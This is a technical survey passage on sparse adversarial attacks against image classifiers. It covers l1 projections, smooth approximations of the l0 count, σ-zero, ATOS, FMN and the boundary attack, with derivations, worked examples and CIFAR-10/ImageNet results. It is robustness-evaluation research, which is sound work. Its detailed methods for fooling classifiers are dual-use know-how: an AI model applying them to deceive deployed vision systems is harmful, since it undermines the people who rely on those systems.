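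The exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the box subtracts a common amount from every entry, but that amount is calculated to allow for the clipping. Here it is only 0.1, because the box already limits the first entry. The result is (0.2, 0.8), which uses the whole budget and changes the score by 2.2. Croce and Hein prove that clipping after projection never gives a larger l1 size than the exact method, and usually gives a smaller one when the box limits some entries. An attack that clips afterwards therefore can't reach part of the allowed set, and may make a model look more robust than it is. The exact projection takes little more computation. Wang and colleagues had already derived the form of its solution, and Croce and Hein showed that the computation grows as d log d for d inputs, as it does for the l1 ball alone.

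*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) describes an earlier attack that takes the box into account. It uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which avoids projection by moving towards the best point of a linear approximation. The attack ranks inputs by gradient size and computes how far each can move before reaching the edge of the box.

Croce and Hein's attack, l1-APGD, combines the exact projection with steps that become sparser over time. On a CIFAR-10 image, it first changes the 614 values with the largest gradients, a fifth of the total, all by the same amount. After every 4% of its iterations, it sets the number of values to change in each step to two thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far. If this number has nearly stopped falling, the attack also reduces its step size. Otherwise it returns to the largest step size and restarts from the best perturbation.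 The full version spends 30% of its iterations with a budget of 3ε, 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε, because good solutions are easier to find in a larger set.

With 100 iterations and ε = 12, l1-APGD reduced the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE and 37.7% for EAD, which used nine times as many iterations. l1-APGD beat every competing attack on eleven of twelve models. The other model had strong gradient masking, and a black-box search did much better on it. The exact projection accounts for only part of l1-APGD's lead, since adding it to SLIDE helped only slightly.

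### How many inputs the l1 attacks change

All three attacks treat a small l1 norm as a substitute for a small count. Cinà and colleagues measured the count itself for EAD and SparseFool, letting each attack run for 1,000 iterations. Their CIFAR-10 results for four adversarially trained models, labelled C1 to C4, give the share of test images misclassified within 24 features, within 50 and with any number:

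| Model | Attack | Within 24 | Within 50 | Any number | Median features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | EAD | 16.3% | 30.4% | 100% | 90 |
| C1 | SparseFool | 18.7% | 18.8% | 56.4% | 3,072 |
| C2 | EAD | 9.7% | 11.4% | 100% | 360 |
| C2 | SparseFool | 19.7% | 21.2% | 98.7% | 3,070 |
| C3 | EAD | 13.0% | 13.2% | 100% | 800 |
| C3 | SparseFool | 20.5% | 24.4% | 58.3% | 3,072 |
| C4 | EAD | 24.2% | 24.8% | 100% | 768 |
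| C4 | SparseFool | 31.8% | 43.1% | 91.1% | 69 |

EAD always found an adversarial image, but seldom a sparse one. C3, a model that Croce and Hein trained against l1 attacks, misclassifies about 12.9% of test images before any attack, so almost all of EAD's 13.0% success rate within 24 features comes from images that needed no perturbation. Cinà and colleagues' own l0 attack found sparser solutions, with a median of 32 features on C3 and 11 on C1. EAD can miss such solutions because it compares successful images by l1 norm or elastic-net penalty, which can be lower for many tiny changes than for a few large ones.

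Where SparseFool's median was 3,072, at least half of the images either needed a change to every feature or resisted the attack entirely. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.21% of pixels it changed on ImageNet. The flat approximation to the boundary may lie outside the box, in which case the linear solver would push one feature after another to its limit until none remained. The failure depends on the model, because SparseFool's median was only 69 on C4, which Jiang and colleagues trained against l1 attacks in 2023.

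On ImageNet, where Cinà and colleagues left out SparseFool, EAD's median ranged from 42 to 981 features over four models.

### Spread-out perturbations inside the l1 ball

An l1 budget permits sparse perturbations but doesn't require them. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 12 is almost enough to change all 3,072 values in an image by 1/255, the smallest step an image file can store. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether l1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They kept the l1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value, lowering the cap in steps from 1 to 2/255.

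They ran l1-APGD, SLIDE and the l1 version of FMN, a minimum-norm attack, on six combinations of data set and normally trained model. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. They counted only images the model had originally classified correctly. For each of the 18 combinations of attack, data set and model, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

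A cap of 32/255 or lower was enough in every setting. At the selected caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest change shrank by 80%. Its effective support, defined as ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², rose by 177%. Effective support equals the count when all changes have the same size and is lower when a few dominate. For the perturbation (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0), it is about 2.5, although the count is 3. The selected cap was 2/255 in two settings, both on CIFAR-100. An attack that uses its whole budget of 4 under that cap must change at least 510 values.

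Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image with the l1 size that the capped attack had used. At this matched size, the median effective support for l1-APGD on ImageNet was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it, so the difference was not simply due to the capped attack using less of its budget.

However, the attacks had to search under the cap from the start. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished l1-APGD perturbations to a cap of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, only 46.7% still fooled the model, compared with 92.2% when the attack applied the cap throughout. For FMN, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. Conventional l1 perturbations thus rely on their large changes, although the same attacks can usually find other perturbations that work without them.

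Two of the results should be read with some caution. On one ImageNet model, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed solutions, which made the 95% threshold easier to meet than it should have been. Results also varied more among adversarially trained models. On two models trained against linf attacks, l1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. The case against equating l1 attacks with sparse ones is therefore strongest for normally trained models.

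Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether l1 is the best norm for concentrating a perturbation. They varied p from 1 to 2 in the lp norm, which raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Their experiments covered nine architectures and four image data sets. For each norm they chose the budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its original value, so that all attacks were equally effective. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, also used to measure income inequality, and the Hoyer measure, which depends on the ratio of the l1 to the l2 norm. Both give little weight to very small changes.

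Both measures peaked near p = 1.3 instead of at p = 1. When Duhme and colleagues also required smooth perturbations, the best compromise was between 1.3 and 1.5, usually near 1.3 for convolutional networks and higher for transformers. The peak doesn't show that l1.3 attacks are sparser than l1 attacks, because they used l1-APGD at p = 1 and a Frank-Wolfe method for every larger p, and they attribute the peak mainly to this change of algorithm. They also contradict themselves on whether l1-APGD or the Frank-Wolfe method at p = 1.01 scored as sparser on these measures. By the strict count, l1-APGD changed more pixels on most models.

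In theory, for any p above 1, the steepest step changes every input with a nonzero gradient, in proportion to the gradient's size raised to the power 1/(p − 1), unless the box constraint limits the change. At p = 1.3, an input with half the largest gradient moves about a tenth as far as the input with the largest. At p = 1.01, it moves about 10^−30 times as far, which is too little to alter a stored pixel value. The number of changed inputs can therefore be small in practice, even though the norm does not favour exact zeros.

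After Duhme and colleagues adversarially trained the models, attacks with p near 1 changed almost the whole image. They conclude that adversarial training protects particularly well against sparse attacks. Their data aren't enough to show this, because an l1 attack that changes many pixels may have missed a solution that changes only a few, as EAD did on C3.

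## Smooth functions that approximate the count

The l1 norm has a useful gradient, but it penalises a change of 0.5 ten times as much as a change of 0.05, although each adds one to the count. A closer approximation rises quickly near zero and then levels off, so it penalises every changed entry about equally. Such a function cannot be convex, because once a convex function starts to rise, it must keep rising at least as steeply.

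### A smooth version of the squared sign

The sign function returns 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. Its square is 1 for every nonzero number, so adding up the squared signs of the entries of a perturbation gives exactly its l0 norm. Cinà and colleagues start from this identity in σ-zero, their minimum-norm attack. They replace sign(x) with x/√(x² + σ), where σ is a small positive constant. This fraction is close to 1 or −1 when x is much larger in size than √σ, and it passes smoothly through 0 in between. Squaring it gives the cost of one entry:

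s(x) = x²/(x² + σ).

By the quotient rule, its slope is

s′(x) = [2x(x² + σ) − 2x³]/(x² + σ)² = 2xσ/(x² + σ)².

For positive x, the slope is greatest at x = √(σ/3), where its derivative, 2σ(σ − 3x²)/(x² + σ)³, is zero. At that point, s is 1/4 for any σ. Cinà and colleagues use σ = 0.001 in their main experiments, so the slope is greatest at a change of about 0.018, or between four and five of the 255 brightness steps in an image file.

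| Change x | Cost s(x) | Slope s′(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.018 | 0.25 | 20.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The slope at 0.01 is more than 200 times the slope at 0.3. Gradient steps that lower the surrogate therefore shrink the smaller change quickly and leave the larger one almost unchanged. A small change remains only if the attack loss has a large enough gradient in the opposite direction.

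### Why entries never quite reach zero

Suppose a perturbation changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.001. Its l0 norm is 3,072, but its surrogate value is only about 3.07. Three changes of 0.3 have a surrogate value of 2.97, so a perturbation that alters the whole image scores nearly the same as one that alters three values. Rounding when the image is saved would erase changes as small as 0.001, but a file can store a change of 1/255, and changing every value by that amount still gives a surrogate value of only about 47.

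Gradient descent tends to produce such perturbations. When x is far below √σ, the slope is roughly 2x/σ, so a step of size η multiplies the entry by 1 − 2η/σ. If η is a twentieth of σ, each step shrinks the entry by a tenth of its current value, and it never reaches zero. The squared l2 norm behaves the same way.

The attack loss adds to the difficulty because the surrogate has zero slope at x = 0, so even a weak loss gradient moves an entry away from zero again. The l1 norm, by contrast, has a corner at zero, so an entry stays there until the loss gradient is larger in magnitude than the slope of the penalty.

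A smooth surrogate therefore needs a separate step that sets entries of the perturbation to zero. Cinà and colleagues use a threshold that adapts during the attack. When they removed this threshold in attacks on two CIFAR-10 models, the median perturbation changed more than 3,000 of the 3,072 features.

### Three other penalties

The Gaussian version of the count is older than adversarial attacks on deep networks. Mohimani, Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2008), in *A fast approach for overcomplete sparse decomposition based on smoothed L0 norm*, used a smoothed count to find sparse solutions of linear systems with more unknowns than equations. They reported that their method was two to three orders of magnitude faster than solvers that minimise the l1 norm, with the same or better accuracy. For noisy data, Firouzi, Farivar and colleagues (2008), in *Approximate Sparse Decomposition Based on Smoothed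 L0-Norm*, minimised a weighted sum of the smoothed count and a penalty for poor fit. Sparse attacks use an objective of the same form, with the classifier's loss in place of that penalty.

The Gaussian cost of one entry is 1 − exp(−x²/(2σ²)), which is steepest at x = σ. This σ is a distance, whereas the σ in σ-zero is a squared distance. With σ = 0.0224, the Gaussian has the same curvature at zero as σ-zero's surrogate with σ = 0.001. At x = 0.1, the Gaussian's slope is then 0.009, compared with 1.65 for σ-zero, and at x = 0.3 the Gaussian's slope is below 10^−36.

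The half-power penalty is the square root of the absolute change, and its slope grows without limit as the change approaches zero. SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) starts as a straight line of slope β, like the l1 norm. Beyond β its slope falls, reaching zero at aβ, and the penalty is constant from there on. Statisticians usually set a to 3.7. Both penalties have a corner at zero, despite the word "smoothly" in SCAD's name.

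| Cost for x > 0 | Slope | At zero | Pull on large changes | Exact zeros from a proximal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero: x²/(x² + σ) | 2xσ/(x² + σ)² | Flat | Fades as 2σ/x³ | No |
| Gaussian: 1 − exp(−x²/(2σ²)) | (x/σ²)·exp(−x²/(2σ²)) | Flat | Almost none beyond a few σ | No |
| Half power: √x | 1/(2√x) | Infinitely steep | Fades slowly | Yes |
| SCAD | β, then (aβ − x)/(a − 1), then 0 | Corner of slope β | None beyond aβ | Yes |

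A proximal step, such as soft-thresholding, replaces an entry's provisional value z with the value t that minimises (t − z)²/2 plus the penalty at t. Where the penalty is smooth, z − t equals the penalty's slope at t. The σ-zero and Gaussian penalties have zero slope at zero, so t can be zero only if z was already zero.

For the half-power penalty β√t, a positive solution must satisfy t + β/(2√t) = z. It must also give a lower objective value than t = 0, which requires t/2 + β/√t < z. Both conditions hold with equality at t = β^(2/3) and z = 1.5β^(2/3). Every provisional value below 1.5β^(2/3) therefore becomes exactly zero, and a value just above it shrinks to about two thirds of its size.

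Take the provisional values (0.6, −0.3, 0.02) and β = 0.05 again:

- For the l1 norm, soft-thresholding gives (0.55, −0.25, 0), as before.
- The half-power penalty gives (0.567, −0.25, 0).
- SCAD gives (0.6, −0.3, 0).
- Penalising the count itself gives (0.6, 0, 0), because keeping an entry is worthwhile only if z²/2 exceeds β. This rule is called hard-thresholding.

The shrinkage of the surviving entries is a bias that matters to an attacker. If the network errs only when a pixel changes by the full 0.6, an attack that keeps shrinking that change has to compensate by changing other pixels.

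### PDPGD and the Gradual Sparse Attack

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, built a minimum-norm attack from proximal steps. PDPGD, which stands for primal-dual proximal gradient descent, adjusts the weight between loss and perturbation size as it goes, whereas EAD restarts for each weight. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Take a gradient step to lower log(1 + e^m), where m is the margin.
2. Apply the proximal step for the chosen penalty and clip the image to the box.
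3. Increase the weight on the loss if the network still classifies the image correctly, and reduce it otherwise.
4. Store the perturbation if it fools the network and is no larger than the best so far.

The penalty in PDPGD can be the count itself, the l1 norm, or the absolute change raised to the power 1/2 or 2/3, since each has a closed-form proximal step. To count pixels, Matyasko and Chau apply hard-thresholding to the largest of a pixel's three channel changes and reset the whole pixel if that change is too small. This approximates the exact rule, which keeps a pixel if half the sum of its three squared changes exceeds β. With β = 0.05, the exact rule keeps a pixel whose channels have each changed by 0.25, because half the sum is 0.094. PDPGD resets that pixel because 0.25 is below the cut-off of 0.316.

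On a normally trained CIFAR-10 model, PDPGD changed an average of 3.16 pixels with ten random restarts and 2.86 with a hundred, compared with 3.98 for Croce and Hein's black-box attack and 17.73 for SparseFool. With ten restarts, PDPGD took 22 minutes for 1,000 images, while the black-box attack took more than six hours. With a hundred restarts, PDPGD also had the lowest averages on models trained against linf and l2 attacks, at 3.99 and 4.60 pixels respectively.

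Matyasko and Chau's attack did much worse when Cinà and colleagues tested it. It changed a median of 63, 55 and 75 features on their models C1, C2 and C3, compared with 11, 15 and 32 for σ-zero. Part of the gap may be because Cinà and colleagues ran the attack once with default settings, whereas Matyasko and Chau tuned the learning rate for each model and restarted the attack at least ten times. Cinà and colleagues also counted features, while Matyasko and Chau counted pixels.

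The proximal formula for the half-power penalty returns exact zeros below the threshold, and clipping to the box keeps them at zero. This contradicts another explanation, offered by Cinà and colleagues, that relaxations such as this penalty do not set the lowest components exactly to zero. A more plausible weakness is that, as with l0 projection, an entry set to zero can become nonzero again only if a single gradient step carries it over the threshold.

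*Fast adversarial attacks to deep neural networks through gradual sparsification* (Amini, Heshmati and Ghaemmaghami, 2024) presents the Gradual Sparse Attack, which also relies on proximal steps and can use the l1 norm, the count or SCAD. The attack starts from a dense perturbation and makes it sparser in stages, which avoids fixing the set of changed features early. It minimises the number of changed features rather than the number of changed pixels.

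### How sharp the approximation should be

The constant σ sets a trade-off between accuracy and a useful gradient. With σ = 0.1, σ-zero's surrogate slopes gradually over a wide range but is inaccurate, since a change of 0.3 counts as only 0.47 instead of 1. With σ = 10^−7, it is almost exact for any change that an image file can store, but also almost flat. Its slope at a change of 0.1 is only 0.0002, so minimising the surrogate by gradient descent barely shrinks that change, even if it no longer helps the attack.

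In σ-zero, the thresholding step makes the choice of σ much less important. Cinà and colleagues varied σ from 0.1 to 10^−7 on 1,000 images for each of two models. The median number of changed features stayed between 12 and 14 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and between 5 and 7 on a standard ImageNet model. Only the extreme values of σ noticeably weakened the attack. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.1 lowered the success rate with at most 24 changed features by roughly 5 percentage points, and on ImageNet, σ = 10^−7 lowered it by up to 8.

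An attack without such a step can start with a large σ and reduce it. The Gaussian penalty is convex as long as no change exceeds σ, so at first it acts much like a squared l2 penalty and pushes every entry toward zero. As σ shrinks, the penalty acts mainly on smaller and smaller changes and has little effect on the larger ones, which by then are mostly those that the loss has kept from shrinking. This method is a heuristic, because a good perturbation at one value of σ may not be close to the sparsest one at the next.

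### ATOS and overlapping groups

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, a team that includes all three developers of the Gradual Sparse Attack, apply this schedule to groups of entries. Their attack is called ATOS, for Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity. Its penalty adds up one Gaussian cost per group:

r(δ) = Σ_b [1 − exp(−‖δ_b‖²/(2σ²))],

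where δ_b contains the entries of δ in group b and ‖δ_b‖ is their l2 norm. The derivative with respect to entry j sums over all the groups that contain it:

∂r/∂δ_j = (δ_j/σ²) · Σ_{b∋j} exp(−‖δ_b‖²/(2σ²)).

If each entry is its own group, this is the ordinary Gaussian surrogate. If each group holds the three colour values of a pixel, the penalty approximates the number of changed pixels. Suppose a pixel's changes are (0.6, 0, 0.02) and σ = 0.1. With single entries as groups, the penalty's slope with respect to the third change is about 2. With the pixel as one group, the exponential is about 10^−8 and the slope is nearly zero, because the pixel already counts as changed. The attack can therefore change the pixel's other channels with almost no increase in the penalty.

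For changes that form a patch, the groups are overlapping square windows. On CIFAR-10, Heshmati and colleagues use 4 by 4 windows spaced one pixel apart, so a pixel away from the edge lies in 16 windows. Changing two distant pixels activates 32 windows, but changing two adjacent ones activates only 20, so the penalty favours clusters. On ImageNet, the windows are 16 by 16 and spaced two pixels apart.

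ATOS minimises the cross-entropy towards a target class plus a weight λ_s times σ²r. In an untargeted attack, the target is whichever wrong class is currently the most probable. The factor σ² cancels the 1/σ² in the derivative. Apart from the effect of the loss, a gradient step of size μ therefore multiplies entry j by

1 − μλ_s · Σ_{b∋j} exp(−‖δ_b‖²/(2σ²)).

In the untargeted pixel attack on ResNet152, an ImageNet network, μλ_s was 0.96. One step therefore shrinks a pixel's change to about 4% of its size if the change is far smaller than σ, but leaves a change of several times σ almost intact. The smooth penalty thus acts almost like a threshold near σ.

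For colour pixels, σ starts at √3, the smallest value at which the penalty is convex for all changes up to 1. ATOS halves σ after every 200 iterations, so it reaches 0.0034, just below one brightness step, in the tenth and last stage. ATOS then rounds the image to whole brightness steps, which sets every change of less than half a step to exactly zero. Heshmati and colleagues call this rounding crucial. If the rounded image is not classified as the target class, the attack doubles the weight on the cross-entropy and starts again.

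### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Heshmati and colleagues prove that the perturbations converge to a stationary point of the whole objective. They assume that the perturbations stay bounded, which clipping ensures, and that the objective has the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, a regularity condition that many common functions satisfy. The gradient steps must also be small enough relative to the objective's curvature.

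A stationary point can be far from the sparsest perturbation. For example, two pixels might have identical effects on the logits, so that changing either one by 1, or both by 0.5, causes an error. ATOS starts with no changes, so the two pixels receive the same gradient at every step and their changes remain equal. The attack can settle at (0.5, 0.5), where the penalty has almost no slope for small σ, although (1, 0) changes only one pixel.

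The convex first stage doesn't prevent this, because only the penalty is convex at large σ, and its minimum is at zero perturbation. Heshmati and colleagues write that convexity ensures convergence to a global minimum, but that applies only to the penalty.

The theorem also doesn't fully cover the attack used in the experiments. It applies to one fixed objective, whereas ATOS changes σ every 200 iterations and rounds the result at the end. The paper's curvature bound would limit μλ_s to about 0.58 for colour pixels, even ignoring the curvature of the loss, but the CIFAR-10 pixel attack used 1.4. The bound is conservative, so the attack may well converge anyway, but the proof doesn't establish this for that setting.

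### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Heshmati and colleagues tested ATOS on all the CIFAR-10 test images that a small convolutional network classified correctly, and on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each of two larger networks. The second of these, ViT-S/16, is a vision transformer. The targeted attacks aimed for the class that the network considered least likely. Every attack below succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. The table gives the number of changed pixels, with changed features in brackets:

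| Network | Attack | Untargeted | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | PGD0 | 7 (21) | 22 (65) |
| | Gradual Sparse Attack | 15 (21) | 38 (51) |
| | ATOS, single entries | 10 (14) | 25 (35) |
| | ATOS, pixels | 6 (18) | 16 (47) |
| ResNet152 | PGD0 | 393 (1,179) | 2,496 (7,478) |
| | Gradual Sparse Attack | 503 (548) | 1,338 (1,532) |
| | ATOS, single entries | 131 (141) | 596 (691) |
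| | ATOS, pixels | 98 (256) | 396 (1,160) |
| ViT-S/16 | PGD0 | 170 (509) | 2,966 (8,883) |
| | Gradual Sparse Attack | 142 (165) | 520 (631) |
| | ATOS, single entries | 283 (371) | 705 (899) |
| | ATOS, pixels | 211 (605) | 501 (1,475) |

As expected, the pixel version changed all three channels of nearly every pixel it altered on CIFAR-10, while the single-entry version changed fewer features but spread them over more pixels.

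ATOS did clearly better than its rivals on ResNet152, where the pixel version changed a quarter as many pixels as PGD0 in the untargeted attack. Results on the transformer were mixed. Both rivals changed fewer pixels than ATOS in the untargeted attack, although Heshmati and colleagues say their pixel attack consistently had the lowest count. The Gradual Sparse Attack also changed fewer features in both settings. Tuning may partly explain the difference between networks, since Heshmati and colleagues chose the weights separately for each one, using a λ_s of 0.2 on the transformer and 0.6 to 0.8 on ResNet152.

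Heshmati and colleagues also omit stronger attacks from their comparison, including σ-zero, which appeared more than a year before ATOS, and Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD. Their results therefore can't establish whether the staged Gaussian penalty is better than a fixed surrogate with an adaptive threshold.

ATOS can also limit how visible the changes are by adding a penalty that approximates the linf norm. The penalty's gradient falls almost entirely on the largest changes. On CIFAR-10, limiting the largest change to about 0.03 meant the pixel version of ATOS needed to change 48 pixels instead of 6. The Gradual Sparse Attack needed 76 at a similar limit. On ResNet152, a limit of about 0.02 raised the ATOS count from 98 pixels to 739.

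With overlapping windows, ATOS succeeded on every image in both data sets. Its closest competitor, GSE, succeeded on 98.4% to 100%. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted ATOS attack changed 15 pixels and GSE changed 29. On ImageNet, GSE changed fewer pixels than ATOS, with 558 compared to 666 on ResNet152 and 374 compared to 860 on the transformer.

On ResNet152, ATOS's changes were nevertheless more concentrated than GSE's, touching 998 of the 8 by 8 windows used for scoring, compared with 1,392 for GSE. The corresponding figures for the transformer look unreliable because the reported number of touched windows equals the number of changed pixels in both settings, yet a single changed pixel touches 64 windows unless it is near the edge.

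Heshmati and colleagues show example images for two adversarially trained ImageNet networks but give no pixel counts. The changes in those images are clearly visible and partly resemble the class the network now predicts.

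## Projections that adapt during the attack

A projection with a fixed budget k keeps the k largest entries of the perturbation and sets the rest to zero. An attacker looking for the smallest perturbation would have to run the attack repeatedly with different values of k. Adaptive projections avoid these repeated runs by becoming stricter while the network misclassifies the input and looser while it doesn't. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack adjusts the number of entries it keeps, and σ-zero adjusts the magnitude below which it sets entries to zero.

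### A radius that grows and shrinks

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, designed one attack, FMN, for the l0, l1, l2 and linf norms. FMN maintains an upper limit ε on the size of the perturbation, which we can picture as the radius of a ball. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the perturbation δ.
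2. Update the radius. If the network errs, multiply ε by 1 − γ, and reduce it further if it still exceeds the smallest successful perturbation so far. If the network is right but has erred earlier in the run, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
3. Move δ against the gradient by a step of l2 length α.
4. Project δ onto the ball of radius ε, which for l0 means keeping the ε largest entries, and clip the image to the box.

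With ε = 20 and γ = 0.05, a success reduces the radius to 19 and a failure then raises it to 19.95. The perturbation therefore keeps crossing the decision boundary in both directions. To narrow these swings, γ falls along half a cosine wave, a schedule called cosine annealing:

γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ_0 − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

where k is the current step and K the total number of steps. The step length α follows the same schedule.

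The idea of adapting the projection during the attack comes from DDN, an earlier l2 attack that rescales every perturbation to have exactly size ε. Pintor and colleagues instead treat ε as an upper limit, because rescaling makes exploration harder under sparse norms.

Some parts of this general design fit l0 badly. The count changes only in whole numbers, so a small γ has no effect until many updates have accumulated. At the final γ of 0.0001, reducing the radius from 20 to 19 would take about 500 successes in a row. Before the first success, FMN estimates the remaining distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the dual norm of the gradient. For l1, the dual norm is the largest gradient entry, so a margin of 2 and a largest entry of 4 give an estimate of 0.5. The l0 count has no dual norm because it is not a norm, so an l0 implementation needs a substitute for this estimate.

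FMN also projects before it clips, which can give a different result from projecting exactly onto the ball and the box together. Suppose the provisional perturbation is (0.8, 0.5), the radius is 1, and the first input value can rise by only 0.1. FMN keeps the larger entry and then clips it, which gives (0.1, 0). The exact projection gives (0, 0.5).

In their l0 experiments, Pintor and colleagues compared FMN only with the boundary attack described next, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they chose the best of 12 runs for each image, the medians on three robust CIFAR-10 models were 8, 11 and 14 changes for FMN and 8, 12 and 13 for the boundary attack. When they used one setting for all images, the medians were 11, 17 and 16 for FMN and 28, 44 and 32 for the boundary attack. FMN's main advantage was therefore that it needed less tuning. It also came within 10% of its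 final median after 37 to 71 queries, compared with 58 to 497 for the boundary attack.

### Following the decision boundary

The boundary attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, usually another image from the data set. It finds the decision boundary with a binary search of up to ten steps between this image and the clean one, then moves along the boundary towards the clean image.

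Each move solves a small optimisation problem. Let x be the clean image and x̃ the current one. The attack chooses the step s that minimises ‖x − x̃ − s‖₀ under three conditions: the new image stays in the box, the squared length of s stays below a limit r, and the step lands on a flat approximation to the boundary, defined by the gradient of the margin at x̃. The limit, called the trust region, keeps the step short enough for the flat approximation to be reasonable.

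Staying near the boundary helps when a model masks its gradients, because the gradient is most likely to be informative there. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Brendel and colleagues' attack needed to change a median of 7 of the 3,072 input values (0.23%), compared with 107 for the Jacobian saliency map attack.

The disadvantage is that each step is slow to compute. Brendel and colleagues wrote that solving the step problem had little impact on the run time. But Pintor and colleagues, whose team included Brendel, measured 47 to 50 milliseconds per query for the l0 version on CIFAR-10, compared with 26 to 31 for FMN. The gap was much larger on ImageNet, as the tests of σ-zero below show.

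The attack also depends on its settings and starting point more than Brendel and colleagues' 2019 paper suggests. They found that changing the trust region a hundredfold in either direction altered performance by less than 15%, but they measured this only for l2 and linf. On one robust MNIST model, Pintor and colleagues obtained a median l0 norm of 8 when they tuned the boundary attack for each image and 152 when they used a single setting for all images.

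### σ-zero line by line

σ-zero starts from the clean image, like FMN, and replaces the radius with a threshold τ. It minimises the sum of an attack loss and the smooth count divided by d, the number of input values:

L(x + δ, y) + (1/d) Σ_i δ_i²/(δ_i² + σ).

The loss L is the sum of a margin term and an indicator. While the network classifies the input correctly, the first term equals the margin and the indicator equals 1, and both are 0 once the network misclassifies the input. Cinà and colleagues give the indicator no gradient, so it only makes L ≤ 0 an exact test of whether the attack has succeeded.

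The attack starts with δ = 0, τ = 0.3 and a step size of η = 1, then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to δ.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so that this entry becomes 1 or −1.
3. Subtract η times the result from δ and clip the image to the box.
4. Set every entry of δ smaller in size than τ to zero.
5. Reduce η by cosine annealing.
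6. If the network errs, raise τ by t·η, and otherwise lower it by the same amount. The default for t is 0.01.
7. If the network errs and δ has fewer nonzero entries than the best perturbation so far, store it.

Clipping the margin at zero makes the attack alternate between causing a misclassification and shrinking the perturbation. While the network classifies the image correctly, the margin usually dominates the gradient because the smooth count is divided by d. On a CIFAR-10 image, where d = 3,072, this limits the smooth count's contribution to any gradient entry to about 0.007. Once the network misclassifies the image, the margin's gradient vanishes and only the smooth count remains, so the attack shrinks the perturbation until the network is right again. Carlini and Wagner's objective requires a search over the weight between loss and size for every image, while σ-zero uses a fixed weight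 of 1/d.

Normalisation makes this fixed weight workable. For an entry of 0.3, the smooth count has a slope of about 0.07. Dividing by 3,072 reduces this to about 0.00002, so a step with η = 1 would hardly change the entry without normalisation. Normalisation makes the entry with the steepest slope move by the full η.

The support can grow only while the network still classifies the input correctly. After a successful step, an entry at zero has no gradient, because the margin term no longer contributes and the smooth count is flat at zero. After a failed step, a new entry can move by at most η, so the projection resets it to zero unless η is at least τ. If τ stays near 0.3 and η anneals towards zero, no new entry can be added after about 63% of the run. Later steps mostly remove entries, unless a series of failures lowers τ.

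The threshold also reduces a problem with the l0 projection. In the earlier example with k = 1, the projection dropped a more useful new entry of 0.5 at every step because the old entry was larger. A threshold of 0.3 keeps both, since a new entry only has to exceed the threshold, not the old entry. The attack can remove either one later.

### A worked example with three features

Take an image with three values, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.4), and a linear model with margin

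m = 1.5 − 3δ₁ − 2δ₂ − 0.5δ₃.

The three values can rise by at most 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Raising the first by more than 0.5 causes an error, and no other single change does. With the default settings, η stays very close to 1 during the first iterations of a long run.

| Iteration | δ after the step and clipping | δ after the threshold | Margin | New τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.5, 0.17) | (0.8, 0.5, 0) | −1.9 | 0.31 |
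| 2 | (0.55, −0.5, 0) | (0.55, −0.5, 0) | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.17, 0.17) | (0.8, 0, 0) | −0.9 | 0.31 |
| 4 | (−0.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.30 |

In iteration 1, the smooth count has no slope at δ = 0, so the gradient is (−3, −2, −0.5). Normalising it gives (−1, −0.67, −0.17), and subtracting this from δ gives (1, 0.67, 0.17). Clipping limits the first two entries to 0.8 and 0.5, and the threshold sets the third to zero. The model now misclassifies the input, with two features changed.

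In iteration 2, only the smooth count contributes to the gradient. Its slope is about 0.004 at 0.8 and 0.016 at 0.5, so the normalised gradient is (0.25, 1, 0). The second entry falls by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5. This change raises the margin, and the model classifies the input correctly again.

In iteration 3, the margin contributes a gradient again. The first entry returns to its limit of 0.8, while the second rises only from −0.5 to 0.17, which is below the threshold, so it is set to zero. The result, (0.8, 0, 0), has one nonzero entry, the smallest possible count, and the attack stores it. In iteration 4, the first entry falls from 0.8 to −0.2, the threshold removes it, and δ is zero again. Iteration 5 then repeats iteration 1.

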